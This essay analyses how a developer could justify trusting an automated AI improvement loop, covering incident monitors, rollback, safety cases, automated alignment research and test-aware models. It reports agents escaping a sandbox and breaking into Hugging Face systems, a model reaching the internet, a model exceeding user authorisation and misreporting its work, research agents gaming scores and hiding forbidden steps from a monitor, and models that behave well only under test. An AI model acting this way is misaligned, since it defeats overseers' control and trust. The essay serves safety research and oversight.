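OpenAI has published some of the few response times from real incidents. In July 2026, its agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. In September, a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

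The September breach is better evidence than the replay because it was live and unstaged, though one success leaves wide uncertainty about the next incident. OpenAI built the new monitoring in response to the Hugging Face incident, so replaying that incident resembles testing an improver on tasks it has already seen. The replay still shows that the monitors cover a known failure, which is worth checking after every change to them.

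Detection helps only if someone can then stop the work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article from a Chinese technology site, describes a control that stops further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the shared system that runs the models, so each research project does not have to build its own. With the September response times and a reviewer who decides at once, the whole process would take about 20 minutes, in which time the company's agents complete about 28 tasks.

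Such alarms are designed to detect conspicuous events like an escape. A slightly worse search ranking would not trigger them, and the company would learn of it only after days of comparison. A developer should therefore state a separate detection time for each kind of fault, instead of one figure for all of them.

A rollback drill can also measure what a rollback leaves behind. The company could release a harmless version that adds a distinctive phrase to its output, let agents use it for a day, and withdraw it without warning. Engineers would then search the agents' notes, saved prompts and training data for the phrase. A real fault would have survived the rollback wherever they find it. Similarly, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including data it generated and work it graded, so that they can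 remove the effects.

### How a safety case joins the evidence

Deciding whether to trust a loop takes more than the results of these tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why the risk from a system is acceptable before they develop or deploy it.

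A case for the code-search loop would begin with a precise claim, such as "updates to this tool, for these 200 agents and with these permissions, will cause at most one harmful release in ten years". Claims about the gate, the dependent agents, detection and rollback would support it, each with its own evidence and assumptions. The case would also list the conditions under which it expires, such as the company adding a new model or giving the agents access to new files.

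Combining the claims can reveal a weakness that no single test shows. Suppose the company considers 36 combined releases a year and one in ten is harmful. If the gate misses 1% of harmful releases, one will get through about every 28 years. But if the 300 planted faults represent only ten types, the same perfect test result is compatible with a miss rate of 26%, or about one harmful release a year. Whether the company meets its claim therefore depends on whether it can justify treating the faults as 300 separate observations.

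The case must also account for safeguards that share blind spots, as two reviewing models can. If the monitors miss every fault that the gate misses, they add no protection. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that shared blind spots can make a safety assessment badly wrong even when each piece of evidence in it is correct.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which its most advanced models learn from rewards. OpenAI would like these documents to meet the standard of safety cases but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous as safety cases for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings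 behaviour that is hard to predict.

OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating rules and investigations of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes technical measures such as records of agents' actions that nobody can alter and repeated attacks on the test environment to find gaps. Under the operating rules, IT之家 reports, several senior managers review each case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

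Many of these measures would help support the claims about detection and rollback, but a list of good practices does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the full version a good list to aim for but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This would be useful for a loop because blocked attempts show how often only the safeguards prevent harm.

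The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, as the Indian Express notes, and do not cover the use of models inside or outside the company, so a nightly edit to a shared tool would not need a safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It does not commit the company to reviewing harness changes between those steps.

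A safety case deserves more trust if it can fail. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is one sign that its tests can block a release. According to press reports quoted by thezvi, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more often went beyond what users had authorised. Such decisions are still too rare for outsiders to tell how consistently the company would make them. In an early discussion, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, cautioned readers not to expect high confidence from the safety-case sketches of 2024. It expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments, however well a developer organised the argument.

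### Automated researchers that repair alignment failures

If agents can also repair unsafe behaviour, a loop might correct some of its own faults. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents could repair ten failures, including deception, flattery of users and leaks of private information. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to retrain a small model that showed it. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and each search lasted up to 48 hours.

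The agents worked towards a score from three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, so the agents could not succeed by improving one measure and neglecting another.

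Several safeguards resemble those a promotion gate needs. The agents never saw the test examples, and the operating system blocked their access to another benchmark. A monitor had to approve each method's code before it ran, and any later edit cancelled the approval. The agents also had to describe each method in writing before seeing its results, so they could not invent a justification afterwards.

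For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark that the agents could not access. The researchers chose one method per failure for further tests on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. In Petri, a test that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the chosen methods did better than the original models in almost every setting. The researchers rightly treat Petri as the final test because they used the hidden benchmark, not Petri, to choose the methods. Searches guided by only one benchmark did not produce gains that generalised.

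The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct contest.

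The check for lost abilities is also lenient. It rejects a method only if the new model's confidence interval on a general benchmark lies entirely below the original model's. If each score has a margin of error of two points, a loss of nearly four points could pass. The check protects against severe damage, but a company that shares a model among many agents would need a stricter limit.

The monitors found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, while others built training data to imitate a benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, and estimating how much they missed would require planting violations on purpose. The agents also used the same model as the monitor that approved their code, so they could share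 blind spots.

The study is good evidence that agents can repair a known failure when people have built varied tests for it, but it does not show that they can discover one nobody has described. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples and brought its scores close to those of the released model. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten failures they measured, not the model's alignment as a whole.

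Bowkis and colleagues explain why the harder part may not follow from the easier one. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful model a chance to cause serious harm and see what happens, so they have to judge whether results from substitute tests apply to the real situation. People may judge this badly, and training agents to satisfy people may teach the agents to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. An agent might also make a mistake that few people would look for, such as saving a test of deceptive behaviour as scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

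The argument is mostly conceptual, so it doesn't show how often such errors will occur. It applies most strongly to plans in which each generation of agents produces the safety evidence for the next. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out such plans, because the evidence isn't a proof, but mistakes can still accumulate, as harmful changes do over a long series of releases. A test that people maintain outside the chain of agents could catch these mistakes later.

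### If the improver behaves differently when tested

All of this evidence could mislead if a capable improver recognises tests and behaves well only during them. Suppose an improver would do something harmful in 1% of real tasks. If it cannot tell tests from real work, it has a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without doing any harm. If it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, the chance rises to 74%. If it recognises every test, passing them is no evidence of how it behaves in real tasks.

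OpenAI proposes that developers track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which training must stop. Such tracking helps, but it can miss a model that recognises a test without showing any sign of it.

The objection weakens some kinds of evidence more than others. A ranking rule is fixed code that behaves the same in a test as in use, unless someone has written it to detect the difference, and a reviewer can check for that. Testing the gate with planted faults also does not depend on the improver's good conduct. The objection is stronger for agents that act on their own judgement, including any model that reviews changes, since a reviewing model might recognise that a fault was planted.

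Independent tests can make it less useful for agents to recognise when they are being tested. In a staged release, the agents do ordinary work for real users, so there is no artificial test to recognise. A separate system records the results, and the improver doesn't choose which tasks count. An edit that causes harm only under rare conditions, or a month after release, could still pass. The trial also exposes real users to any fault it reveals.

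Limits on authority restrict what the improver can do, whatever its reasons. If the search tool cannot open files that contain passwords, no edit to its ranking code can put those passwords in the results. A proof about the permission check holds even if the improver behaves badly. For the same reason, separating the powers to propose, test and approve changes reduces the trust that the improver needs.

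These limits can fail too. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on isolated environments. It learned from the Hugging Face incident not to rely on isolation alone, and now has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of them. These exercises are useful evidence about the barriers if the models try as hard during an exercise as they would outside it.

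Outside assessors can test whether a developer's evidence depends on a model's good behaviour. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded attempts to undermine safeguards, whether demanding tests provoke such attempts, whether any occurred in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind them. Finding no attempts would mean little unless Apollo can also show that the monitors would have caught one.

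Apollo plans to publish its conclusions and their limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Without broad access, an assessor may have to take the developer's word for which records are relevant.

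The company could reasonably accept some uncertainty about how the improver behaves when it edits the code-search tool if a verified permission check keeps passwords out of reach, staged releases limit the damage and engineers can withdraw a bad version. It would need much stronger evidence to let the improver edit the permission check, the monitors or the tests, because a mistake there could weaken the protections that make the uncertainty acceptable.
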